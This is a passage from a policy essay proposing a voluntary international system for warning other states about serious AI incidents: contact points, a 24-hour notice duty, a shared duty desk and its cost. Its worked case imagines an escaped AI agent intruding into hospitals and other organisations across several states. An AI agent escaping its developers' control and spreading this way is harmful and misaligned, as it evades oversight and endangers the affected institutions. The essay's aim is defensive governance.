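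There are some reasons to be less pessimistic about agreement between rivals. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions even though his government did not sign. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed the nuclear notification convention in 1986, during the Cold War. The convention did not open their weapons programmes to anyone, and each wanted to hear about the others' accidents. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, argued at a forum in September that countries with different approaches to regulation could still agree on incident reporting (Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). A duty to warn about escaped agents is probably the easiest part of this regime for rivals to accept.

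Companies can also join without their governments. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose developers in the United States and China are involved in 90% of serious incidents, and developers in participating states in the other 10%. If only governments join, the promise to report covers 10% of incidents. If companies responsible for half of the remaining 90% also sign, it covers 55%. Recruiting one large developer could easily matter more than recruiting a dozen governments whose countries have none.

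Market access is the strongest means of persuasion. In a video message to the Barbados summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency as "a condition of the sale". The 1987 Montreal Protocol used similar pressure by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that did not join. Such pressure works only if enough governments with large markets act together, and it could provoke retaliation from the United States. Governments could reduce that risk by applying the same notice rule to every developer, wherever it is based.

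### A minimum version for willing states

The smallest useful system could start among the countries already discussing Singapore's pilot. The design below rests on analogy, and its numbers are placeholders.

1. **Contacts.** Each state names a contact point that answers at all hours. The UN's cyber directory could supply many of the first names, and companies that sign up could use the list too.
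2. **A short notice.** Everyone uses one form, which takes a few minutes to complete and covers the events on the draft trigger list.
3. **A 24-hour promise.** Governments and participating companies promise to warn every affected state they can identify, including states outside the group.
4. **A shared duty desk.** Three AI institutes in different time zones take turns to receive notices, match evidence and send confidential alerts.
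5. **Exercises and a review.** Unannounced tests take place every three months. After a year the members publish the response times and decide whether to make any of the duties binding.

Keeping two people on duty at the desk at all times would take about ten full-time staff, assuming each works 1,700 hours a year (2 × 8,760 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 10.3). At $200,000 per person, including overheads, the desk would cost roughly $2 million a year, which even a few small states could afford.

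The agreement between governments could be a statement of intent, like the one Britain and Norway signed on 12 November to strengthen cooperation on AI, including between their AI institutes. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal rights or obligations. It also includes no duty to warn of an incident, so members would need to add one. Even if their agreement were not legally binding, members could make the duty binding on companies through national law or public procurement terms.

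This version could send an alert but could not declare an emergency with agreed consequences. It would have no emergency fund, no power to order a shutdown and no right to enter a developer's premises. Its members could protect honest notices only in their own courts, and they would learn about military systems only what a government chose to tell them. A company that had signed might still say nothing if the news was bad enough. It could lose public contracts in the member states as a result, but only long after the incident.

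In the worked case, suppose States B, C and D have joined and State A has not. B sends its alert on day 2, when 20 organisations are affected, so hospitals in C and D can start looking for the intruder. If the developer in A has signed, it recognises its agent on day 4 and warns all three states by day 5, when about 57 organisations are affected. If it hasn't signed, it has no duty to answer B's query, and State A has made no commitments either. B, C and D can block the agent and repair their software, but they can't make anyone in State A stop it. They also can't require anyone to send specialists to State D.
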